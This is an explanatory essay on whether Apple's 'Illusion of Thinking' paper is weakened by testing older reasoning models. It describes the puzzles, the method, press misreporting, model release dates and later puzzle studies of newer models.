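# The objection that Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" paper tested only older reasoning models

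## What Apple's researchers tested and what they concluded

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), an Apple research paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tests AI systems that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave several of these systems four kinds of puzzle and gradually made the puzzles larger. Past a certain size, every system's success rate fell to about zero, which the authors call "accuracy collapse". A common objection is that they tested older models, namely Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, so the results provide little evidence about stronger systems such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The strength of this objection depends on what the authors measured and how far their conclusions went beyond it.

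Apple's researchers posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 7 June 2025, revised it in July and November, and presented it in December at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The revisions changed some puzzle sizes and softened some wording but left the main results in place.

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short unit of text, often part of a word, and developers count and cap a model's output in tokens. A large reasoning model, or LRM, is a language model trained further, usually by rewarding correct answers, to write a long chain of intermediate text before its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes these chains, also called thinking traces, as "streams of synthetic text". Users can read the trace in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but OpenAI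 hides it in its o-series, which includes o3-mini.

Developers usually present reasoning models with scores on mathematics and coding tests. Shojaee and colleagues distrust those scores because the test questions may have been in the training data. They compared reasoning models with standard ones on mathematics, giving both the same number of tokens. The two scored about the same on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The reasoning models did slightly better on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and their lead was larger on the 2025 examination. The larger lead could mean that reasoning helps more on harder problems, or that older questions had leaked into training. Human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024, so the newer examination was probably not harder, and leaked questions may explain the gap. With a puzzle, by contrast, the experimenter can raise the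 difficulty in small steps without changing the rules.

### The four puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, which start in a stack on the left peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the right peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, the shortest solution takes seven moves. In the table below, disk 1 is the smallest and each stack is listed from bottom to top.

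| Move | Left peg | Middle peg | Right peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| 1. Disk 1 to the right | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2. Disk 2 to the middle | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Disk 1 to the middle | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4. Disk 3 to the right | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5. Disk 1 to the left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6. Disk 2 to the right | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7. Disk 1 to the right | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

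Moves 1 to 3 take the two small disks aside, move 4 takes the largest across, and moves 5 to 7 put the small ones back on top of it. The same method works for any number of disks, N, by moving N − 1 disks aside, moving the largest, and moving the N − 1 disks back. The number of moves is T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1, which gives T(N) = 2^N − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, which takes 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight, and 1,023 for ten. The method stays the same, but solving the puzzle requires more correct moves in a row.

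In Checker Jumping, N red checkers stand on the left of a single line of squares and N blue ones on the right, with one empty square between them. The two colours must change places. A checker may slide forward into the empty square or jump forward over one checker of the other colour, but may never move backward. The shortest solution has (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves, or 15 for three checkers of each colour. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes N^2 jumps, and the remaining distance takes 2N slides.

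River Crossing starts with N actors and their N agents on one bank of a river. They must all cross in a boat that cannot travel empty and that holds two people when there are two or three pairs, or three people when there are more. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. Two pairs can cross in five trips and three pairs in eleven. Blocks World starts with N lettered blocks in two stacks and one free space. The solver can move only the top block of a stack and must interleave the blocks into a single stack. With four blocks, the stacks A-B and C-D have to become D-B-C-A. In both puzzles the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to N, far more slowly than in the Tower of Hanoi.

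The first version of the paper included some puzzle sizes that the revised version leaves out. In a critical post, the blogger Sean Goedecke describes Towers of Hanoi with up to twenty disks, the largest of which would take more than a million moves to solve. The revised version stops at twelve. River Crossing had a worse problem. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, but the first version included such sizes and counted the models' failures on them. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose author credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, lists "puzzle impossibilities" among its complaints, and the revised paper stops at five pairs. The mistake was embarrassing for a study of reasoning, but it does not affect the failures at three pairs, where a solution exists.

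### Models and method

Most of the models come in pairs, one with reasoning and one without, so that the authors could see what the extra text buys.

| Model | What it is | What the authors used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | Anthropic's reasoning model | Accuracy, tokens spent, close study of traces |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | The same model answering directly | Comparison with thinking on |
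| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek's reasoning model | Accuracy, tokens spent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | The standard model behind R1 | Comparison with R1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | A smaller model trained on R1's outputs | Accuracy, tokens spent |
| o3-mini, at medium and high effort | OpenAI's small reasoning model, trace hidden | Final accuracy and tokens spent only |

Shojaee and colleagues count five thinking models because they list o3-mini's two effort settings separately. They focused the study on Claude and DeepSeek because those models show their reasoning traces. The November version adds one more pair in an appendix, the reasoning model QwQ-32B and the standard model Qwen2.5-32B, both from the Chinese company Alibaba.

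The prompt explained the rules, gave a small worked example and asked for the complete list of moves in a fixed format. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The researchers collected 25 answers per model for each size of each puzzle, with the usual randomness in token choice, and set aside answers that did not follow the format.

A simulator, a short program that tracks the state of the puzzle, then replayed each list of moves. For the Tower of Hanoi, it checked at every step that the peg existed and had a disk on it, that the named disk was on top, and that it did not land on a smaller disk. At the end, it compared the final position with the goal. A solution could be longer than necessary, but a single illegal move made the whole attempt a failure. Solving the puzzle with eight disks therefore took at least 255 moves, all of them legal.

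A model that solves a puzzle one time in ten will still fail all 25 attempts about 7% of the time, so a score of zero at a single puzzle size doesn't rule out a small success rate. The case for a collapse rests on scores staying at zero as the puzzles grow.

### What they found

The results fall into three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or slightly better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On large puzzles, both kinds failed completely, even when allowed the same number of tokens, although the reasoning models reached larger sizes before failing.

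Claude's reasoning traces showed the same pattern. On easy puzzles, a correct solution often appeared early, but the trace then continued through wrong alternatives, which researchers call overthinking. On medium-difficulty puzzles, the wrong attempts came first and the correct solution came late. Beyond the collapse point, the puzzle size at which accuracy reaches about zero, the traces contained no correct solutions.

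Accuracy drops steeply on the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues report success rates above 50% on instances that need roughly a hundred moves (six or seven disks), but almost nothing in Claude's traces is correct from eight disks upward. The collapse point varies by model. DeepSeek-R1 still succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks and reached zero at nine.

The models failed much sooner on River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, yet failed on River Crossing with three actor-agent pairs, which takes only 11. The length of the solution therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The size of the search doesn't explain much either, since there are far fewer possible sequences of 11 crossings than of 255 disk moves. The researchers suspect that River Crossing with more than two pairs is rare on the web, so the models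 saw few examples in training. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with their case for puzzles, which they recommend partly as a way to avoid contamination. If familiarity explains why models fail later on one puzzle than on another, then the point at which they collapse depends on their training data as well as on how well they reason. The researchers more or less accept this in the revised text, and advise interpreting the effect of size within each puzzle, not between puzzles.

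Two further findings surprised the researchers more than the collapse itself. The first was that reasoning traces grew longer as the puzzles grew, but began to shrink close to the collapse point, although most were well short of the token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. The paper's first version called it a consistent pattern across all three model families, while the revised version more cautiously calls it a "common pattern across most experiments". The shorter traces show that the models did not fail simply because they ran out of tokens, but they don't explain why the models stopped early.

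The other surprise came when the authors gave the solution away. They added the recursive recipe for the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt, in the step-by-step notation programmers use, so that a model only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and the collapse came at about the same size. Since finding a method ought to cost more than following one, they concluded that the weakness lies at least partly in execution: keeping track of the disks through a long run of steps. (Where in a solution the first wrong move tends to fall, and whether randomness in choosing tokens is to blame, are separate matters that the revised appendix also takes up.)

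The revised version repeats the experiment with Checker Jumping and again reports no real gain. The Tower of Hanoi result is stronger evidence, because the procedure supplied for Checker Jumping is only a search that tries each legal move in turn and backs up when stuck. A model that follows it still has to do nearly all of the work of finding the solution.

### From three models to a barrier

The paper's narrowest claim is that the tested models, under the prompts and limits used, failed on these puzzles beyond certain sizes. The evidence for this is good, except for the river crossings that were impossible to solve.

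The abstract makes a broader claim, that "frontier LRMs face a complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities". The list of contributions names Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini after an "e.g.", as examples of these models. The introduction's examples also include OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini Thinking, none of which the team tested. The measurements support the broader claim only if the tested models were typical of the reasoning models of the day. The older-models objection primarily disputes that assumption.

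In the preprint's conclusion, Shojaee and colleagues go further and write that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". This claim is about the method developers use to build reasoning models, not just the existing products. If it is right, better models built the same way should also break down on puzzles that are large enough. The November text keeps the idea in its discussion of shrinking traces, which they say suggest "a fundamental scaling limitation in the thinking capabilities of current reasoning models".

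Shojaee and colleagues hedge their conclusions with "may" and "suggest", and in a section on limitations they describe the puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". They also toned down the end of the abstract. The version still on Apple's website raises "crucial questions" about the models' "true reasoning capabilities", but by November they had removed "crucial" and "true" while keeping the paper's title.

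## What the older-models objection says and whether its premises are true

Shojaee and colleagues ran a handful of models and drew a conclusion about "frontier LRMs". The older-models objection concerns that step. Someone who makes it can accept the puzzles, the scoring and every number in the paper, and still doubt that the sample supports the conclusion. Written out, the argument goes like this:

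1. Apple's researchers measured the collapse only in certain reasoning models, chiefly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.
2. Stronger reasoning models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were already available when the paper came out.
3. The stronger models might not have failed in the same way, or at the same sizes.
4. So the results do not establish that frontier reasoning models in general collapse, still less that the usual way of building them has run into a barrier.

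The first two steps are documented. The third was a guess when people first made it, and the objection depends mostly on it. Every study generalises from a sample, so leaving out some models is a flaw only if they differ from the tested ones in a way that affects how they handle long puzzles.

### Who made the argument

Clear statements of the objection from June 2025 are scarce. The best one comes from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who posted a short list of complaints on Twitter within days of the paper's release. Greenblatt bet that models Apple had not tested, in particular o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI's successor to o3-mini), would do better. He thought they would probably come close to solving most of the puzzles whose solutions fit within the permitted length.

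Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of language models, lists "bigger models might do better" as the fourth of seven replies in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (2025), but names nobody who made it. Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, came close to it when he called talk of language models "hitting a wall" premature, as VentureBeat reported. His remark was about forecasts, however, and does not depend on which models Apple tested.

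The same is true of a more careful argument by Lawrence Chan in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (11 June 2025). Chan argues that anyone who claims a fundamental limit must explain why it will survive further progress, because earlier limits often did not. In 2020 GPT-3 could barely add two-digit numbers, and five years later language models could often finish software tasks that take a person an hour. Chan's demand would be fair even if Apple had tested o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It addresses the suggestion of a barrier, not whether the tested models were typical of their day.

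Most critics in those weeks faulted the test itself, and their complaints would apply to any model, however new. One complaint was that the longest answers exceeded the models' output limits. A tower of 13 disks takes 8,191 moves, and at roughly ten tokens a move the answer alone is longer than the 64,000 tokens that Claude and R1 could write. When Chan reran the Tower of Hanoi test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with nine or more disks, the model wrote that the job needed too many tokens, set out the correct method, and then gave a wrong list of moves without working through it. This behaviour may well explain the shrinking traces, but it does less to explain the failures at eight disks, where the answer has only 255 moves. In their November appendix, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move at that size typically came around move 40 or 50, long before any limit.

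Critics also complained that the paper's first version included impossible river crossings, which the authors have since dropped. They also objected to the ban on tools, which forced the models to write out every move even though they can write the few lines of code that solve the Tower of Hanoi at any size. Chan asks why anyone should judge the language model by itself when products such as ChatGPT can run programs. The authors reply that writing a textbook program would not test a model's ability to carry out steps, and they compare the ban to an exam in which students must integrate by hand.

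### Which models the press thought Apple had tested

It is true that Apple's researchers did not run o3 or any version of Gemini, though many people who followed the story in June 2025 would have thought they did. In Live Science's *Cutting-edge AI models from OpenAI and DeepSeek undergo 'complete collapse'*, Ben Turner wrote that the team had tested a group of models including o1, o3 and Gemini on the four puzzles, but none of those three was in the experiments. Kevin Okemwa also wrongly wrote, in Windows Central's *Apple researchers claim OpenAI's o3 model is an "illusion of thinking"*, that the paper had assessed o3 and Gemini alongside Claude and R1. Ten days after the paper appeared, Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* still listed o1 as one of the tested systems, along with three that had been.

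Other reports were not wrong like these, but they were vague about which models Apple had tested. Rory Bathgate, in ITPro's *'A complete accuracy collapse'*, wrote that the paper "specifically names" o1, o3 and the latest Gemini. The paper does name the first two, but Bathgate then described how "these models" had performed. Victor Tangermann, in Futurism's *Apple Researchers Just Released a Damning Paper That Pours Cold Water*, gave o3 and Gemini as examples of models whose abilities the industry overstates, but did not explicitly say that Apple had tested them. VentureBeat named Gemini 2.5 Pro. The only Gemini model in Apple's reference list is the earlier Gemini Flash Thinking, dated January 2025.

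The confusion arises because the paper's introduction includes the untested models among its examples, while the full list of models the team ran appears only in the experiments section, several pages later. Reporters who read the whole paper could get the list right. Information Age's *Puzzles break advanced AI models, Apple research finds*, for example, names only o3-mini, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

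These errors make the objection look mistaken, because if o3 had failed with the rest, nobody could complain that Apple had left it out. Some commentary also stretched the finding beyond the models Apple tested. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus argued that nobody is going to "solve physics" with systems that cannot manage a Tower of Hanoi of eight disks (the text has "pegs"), and by "systems" he meant language models as a class.

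### What else was available on 7 June

Whether stronger models were available is a question of dates. The table gives the first public release of each model.

| Model | Company | Released | Distance from 7 June 2025 | Did Apple test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 138 days before | Yes |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 31 January 2025 | 127 days before | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 103 days before | Yes |
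| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025, as an experimental version | 74 days before | No |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 52 days before | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 | 16 days before | No |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 3 days after | No |

The objection is factually correct about Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Both had been in public use for weeks, and outsiders were testing them. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI systems on puzzles made of coloured grids, had already run o3 while o3-pro was still "upcoming". Its *Which AI reasoning model is best* recommended o3 to anyone who wanted the highest accuracy and did not mind the cost.

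Claude Opus 4 is a weaker example because it came out only sixteen days before the paper, which left little time to rerun the study. The paper's reference list shows that the authors consulted several web pages on 15 May 2025, so they were still working on the text a month after o3 came out and a week before Opus 4 did, though they may have finished the experiments earlier. *OpenAI debuts o3-pro, an updated reasoning model*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits o3-pro with better results than o3 in mathematics, science and coding. Apple could not have used o3-pro, because its launch was still news when Everyday AI published *Apple's Weaponized Research*, an attack on the paper, and the same newsletter issue carried both.

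### What "older" means

People who call the tested models old may mean that a model came out before its rivals, that its own maker has replaced it, or, more loosely, that it is the small, cheap member of a family whose larger member does better. The third meaning has nothing to do with age, but it matters most for o3-mini.

| Tested model | Did it come out before o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro? | Had its maker replaced it by 7 June? | Was it the small member of a family? |
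|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | Yes, with Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May | No, Anthropic made no larger 3.7 model |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | In part, with an updated R1 on 28 May | No |
| o3-mini | Yes | Yes, with o4-mini on 16 April | Yes, beside o3 |

It would be unfair to describe the paper as a study of obsolete systems. The models it tested were three to five months old when it came out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 were also the best reasoning models that Anthropic and DeepSeek offered until late May, so Apple's researchers had good reason to call them frontier models during the work.

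OpenAI built o3-mini, by contrast, to be fast and cheap, so its failures are weak evidence about o3. It was the only OpenAI model in the study, so the study did not test the company's best work. The study also included no Google models. These are large gaps in the evidence for a claim about frontier models, because OpenAI and Google are both leading developers.

Apple's own results make it plausible that the missing models would have behaved differently. The collapse point varied from model to model, and reasoning models collapsed on harder puzzles than non-reasoning models did, so a better reasoner could be expected to collapse on harder puzzles still. But newer models are not better at everything. Live Science cites an OpenAI technical report in which o3 and o4-mini gave false information about people in 33% and 48% of cases, against 16% for the earlier o1. ARC Prize found that reasoning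 systems from every major laboratory failed on the harder version of its grid puzzles, although o3 led on the easier one. On 7 June 2025 it was reasonable to expect o3 to solve somewhat larger puzzles than o3-mini, but much less clear that it would avoid the collapse.

### Why Apple chose these models

Shojaee and colleagues say they chose their models because they needed readable thinking traces, which OpenAI hides. They also wanted each reasoning model to have a standard counterpart, and OpenAI offered no version of o3 with the reasoning switched off.

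This is a good reason for part of the study, because finding where the correct solution appears in a trace requires having the trace. But that analysis used only Claude's traces. The accuracy tests need only the final list of moves, and the team ran them on o3-mini even though its trace was hidden. They also counted o3-mini's thinking tokens and recorded the move at which its answers first went wrong. They could have done all of this with o3 from mid-April onward.

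The accuracy collapse that made the paper famous comes from those tests. The need for readable traces therefore explains why the study focuses on Claude and R1, but not why o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are absent from the accuracy results. Time and money may have played a part, though "The Illusion of Thinking" does not say so.

They had a chance to take the matter up when they revised the paper. The November 2025 version has an appendix that answers five criticisms:

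- that the models ran out of room to write their answers;
- that random choice of tokens caused the errors in long solutions;
- that the impossible river crossings undermine the results for that puzzle;
- that supplying the recipe failed to help only because the models already knew the one for the Tower of Hanoi;
- that the models should have had tools.

The authors ran a new experiment to address the second of these. They set R1 to pick the most likely token every time, which removes the randomness, and its performance on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed one disk earlier than before. They also ran new Checker Jumping tests with a supplied procedure. So they were willing to test the models again when a criticism seemed to call for it.

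The choice of models is not among the five. Perhaps the authors thought the objection was weak, or perhaps they never saw a version that seemed to need an answer, since so few people had stated it clearly. The main comparisons still use the same models as in June, although o3 had been available for seven months by then.

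## How newer models did on the puzzles

When Greenblatt bet that o3 and o4-mini would do better, anyone with access to those models could have checked by giving them Apple's prompts. Few researchers did exactly that. Most follow-ups also changed the task, either by letting the model write a program or by giving it the puzzle a few moves at a time. If a newer model then succeeds, it may be because the task was easier. A follow-up bears directly on the older-models objection only if the newer model faced the same task that the older ones had failed, or if old and new models took the same test and it was hard enough to show a difference between them.

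### Writing a program instead of the moves

The most widely shared reply to Apple's paper is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Claude Opus mostly wrote. Lawsen asked o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for a tower of 15 disks. The full solution has 32,767 moves, but the program needs only a few lines, and the models answered in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" but gives no percentages and says there were too few trials for firm statistics.

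Apple had tested only one of the four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model failed from about eight disks when it had to list the moves, but it succeeded at fifteen when it could write a program. The change of task therefore explains the success, and the test can't show whether o3 or Gemini is any better at listing the moves, which is what Apple measured.

Lawsen meant the piece as a joke. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a later post in which Lawsen calls it "obvious satire" and recalls hearing from a researcher that real conference submissions are often about as good. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called it an "error-ridden joke" and complained that people were still sharing it as a serious rebuttal.

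The worst error was the first version's assumption that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step, so that the text grows with the square of the number of moves. On that assumption, a model would run out of its 64,000 tokens between six and seven disks, close to where Apple saw accuracy fall. In practice models write the list once, so the limit matters only for much taller towers. The revised comment says instead that models choose to stop early, and cites a Twitter user's report of outputs that break off "to avoid making this too long". The reference list also gives Apple's paper the catalogue number of DeepSeek's R1 paper. But the complaint about impossible river crossings was sound.

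Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), three researchers at the drug company Pfizer, made a more serious case for tools in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*. They tested o4-mini on River Crossing with and without the ability to run Python code. Without Python, it failed every nontrivial case, including five pairs with a three-person boat, and sometimes answered that a solvable puzzle was "logically impossible". With Python, it solved the five-pair puzzle by systematic search. For 20 pairs with a four-person boat, its first plan was wrong, but it simulated the plan, found the error and switched to another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, also solved the smaller puzzles with Python but gave an invalid answer for 20 pairs.

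o4-mini failed without the tool and succeeded with it, so the tool made the difference. The failures matter more for the objection, because Greenblatt had bet on o4-mini and a solution for five pairs fits easily within the permitted length. But Khan and colleagues describe a series of chat sessions, not repeated trials with a success rate, so the failures are only weak evidence against the bet.

### Taking the puzzle in pieces

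In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on towers of three to ten disks, with ten trials at each size. To find out whether the length of the answer had caused the failures, they asked for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. According to The Decoder's summary, this worked reasonably well up to seven disks and failed consistently from eight. When the team had two copies of the model take turns, the pair struggled from as few as four disks, mostly making legal moves that looped back to earlier positions.

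Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 also failed at about eight disks, which seems to weaken the objection. But the team had Gemini work in pieces instead of listing every move in one answer, and this may be harder in one respect. A model that writes the full solution can follow the recursive method from the start, while a model given a half-moved tower has to work out how far into the solution it is.

An experiment on older models supports that suspicion. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, first asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3.1 and R1 for complete solutions of up to eight disks, and saw the same collapse as Apple. They then let Claude and V3.1 make one move at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models failed on smaller towers than before, often because they returned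 to an earlier position and repeated what they had done there. Su and colleagues ran each case only once, so the exact sizes mean little. (They also repeat Lawsen's withdrawn token formula, and then remark that the models used fewer tokens than it predicts.)

Splitting the work succeeds far better when the prompt also supplies the method. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disk tower by using a separate call for each move and choosing the move by a vote among several samples. Pushkin and Abbé applied the idea to Checker Jumping in *LEAD* (2026). Both work at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, so by 2026 Apple researchers were running newer OpenAI models on these puzzles. They tested o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both at low reasoning effort, along with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking.

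Their simplest version made a separate call for every move, showing the model only the current board and the winning strategy. A second version sampled the model repeatedly and chose each move by a vote among the samples. In the third, which they call lookahead, the model also predicted eight moves ahead whenever its samples disagreed, and the vote pooled predictions from neighbouring positions. The table gives GPT-5.2's success rates over 50 runs.

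| Checkers of each colour | Moves needed | One call per move | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 failed every run at 15 checkers but solved nearly every run at 16. A single collapse point describes this pattern poorly. Pushkin and Abbé trace the failures to a few hard steps where the model makes the same mistake most of the time, so more votes don't correct it. The mistake is usually in copying out the board. In a long row of identical letters, o4-mini tends to drop a red checker and GPT-5.2 tends to add a blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, but they did not try it.

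The newer model was not always the stronger one. With lookahead at 13 checkers, GPT-5.2 scored 100% and o4-mini 76%, but with voting at 15 checkers, Qwen scored 94% and GPT-5.2 scored 0%. The best results also used far more tokens. Lookahead at 17 checkers took about 43 million tokens per solution, compared with roughly 600,000 for plain single-move calls. These results don't show how far GPT-5.2 would get if it had to find the method itself and write all the moves in one answer.

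Pushkin and Abbé also examined how an error affects later moves. Sinha and colleagues had argued in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. GPT-5.2 also showed the reverse effect. When it got the first move of an eight-move stretch right, it usually got the rest right too.

### Old and new models on the same task

The other half of Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' study comes closest to changing only the model. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro Apple's River Crossing task with minor prompt changes, left out the impossible cases, and again ran ten trials per setting.

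Gemini's ability to ferry 100 pairs across drew attention, but the boat held four people, one more than Apple ever allowed. The extra seat removes most of the difficulty. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the process repeats, with no actor ever separated from their agent. This takes 2N − 3 trips for N pairs, or 197 for 100 pairs, and needs no search. The same method works for the 20 pairs that o4-mini solved with Python. The Decoder's report and the study's own abstract both mention the 100 pairs but not the size of the boat.

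Only the results for the smaller boats can be compared with Apple's. With a boat for three, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble with four pairs and especially five. With a boat for two, the puzzle can be solved for at most three pairs, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues say Gemini had little difficulty "regardless of N", the number of pairs. In Apple's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed with three pairs in that boat. If the newer tests included three pairs, as the wording implies, Gemini solved a puzzle that Claude had failed under almost the same prompt. That would be good evidence for the objection, though from a small number of trials.

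Their explanation of the pattern is less convincing. They say that puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat that holds three have many solutions, but such puzzles have none under the rule they give earlier in the paper.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) ran a larger experiment in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, which Apple's paper had also tested, for the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and varied c. They relabelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution would not help, and explained which disk to move at each step. By default they took about 200 samples for each value of c. Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

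Gemini 2.5 Pro did markedly better than R1, while Flash did about as well as R1. Accuracy still fell away for all three as the list grew. Raju and Netrapalli explain the fall with a formula for the chance a that the whole answer is right:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r is a small noise rate, q is roughly the number of ways in which the model can plausibly go wrong, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. The idea is that small errors build up inside the model in proportion to the length of the task, and the answer goes wrong once they cross a threshold. When q is 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). If such a model gets 95% of lists right at some length, it gets about 53% right at twice that length, 17% after another doubling, and 5% after a third. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length, so the model's accuracy would fall from 95% to about 5% with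 three more disks. In this formula, a better model has a lower r and fails at longer lengths.

The most recent models tested on Apple's kind of puzzle are in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, by Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026). They gave nine puzzles, three of them Apple's, to six models: GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, Alibaba's Qwen Plus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also tested. The researchers wrote their own prompts, asked for the full list of moves and checked it with a program.

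Across all nine puzzles, GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of its tests and Gemini 3 Pro Preview over 70%, well ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On River Crossing, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini kept doing well as difficulty rose, while the other four models often failed from the second of six levels. On Checker Jumping, GPT-5 Pro succeeded up to a higher level than the others, but the models generally failed by the fifth or sixth level. The ranking was different on the Tower of Hanoi. Every model solved the first two levels, but by the fourth GPT-5 Pro was failing and only Gemini and DeepSeek V3.2 were still succeeding.

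In this study, "collapse" means that the model gave no complete answer that the checking program could read. GPT-5 Pro may therefore have cut its list of moves short, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did for Chan, rather than made a wrong move. Utsho and colleagues report results by level but don't say how many disks or pairs each level contains, or how many attempts each model made. Their checking program for Checker Jumping also accepts jumps over a piece of the same colour, which the rules forbid, so some solutions it passed may be invalid.

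*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tests 101 models and includes the Tower of Hanoi among ten hard kinds of problem. It limits the tower to a size whose solution the model has room to write out, which is eight disks for a model that can write 32,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% on the hard problems, and GPT-5's accuracy on the whole benchmark dropped by about 17% without tools. These averages combine the towers with Sudoku, graph colouring and other tasks, so they are weak evidence about Apple's result.

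The table puts the tests closest to Apple's at the top.

| Test | Models | Puzzle | What changed from Apple's test | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | River Crossing, boats for two or three | Almost only the model | 10 per setting | Little trouble in the boat for two; most trouble with four and five pairs |
| Raju and Netrapalli | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, R1 | First moves of a 10-disk tower | Task too, but the same for old and new models | About 200 per length | Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly ahead of R1; all decline |
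| Utsho and colleagues | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three more | Three of Apple's four, by level | Prompts and sizes too, but the same for old and new models | Not stated | The two newest Western models ahead overall; failures at high levels |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Towers of 3 to 10 disks | Task too: a few moves per request | 10 per size | Failure from eight disks |
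| Pushkin and Abbé | o4-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 | Checker Jumping, 11 to 17 of each colour | Task too: method supplied, separate calls | 50 per size | Up to 17 with lookahead |
| Khan and colleagues | o4-mini, GPT-4o | River Crossing, up to 20 pairs | Task too: Python, and a boat for four at 20 pairs | Chat sessions | o4-mini solved 20 pairs with Python and failed at five without |
| Lawsen | o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15-disk tower | Task too: a program, not moves | Few | All succeeded |
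| Su and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Towers of up to 8 disks | Task: one move at a time through a tool | 1 per size | Failed earlier than with full lists |

### What nobody seems to have run

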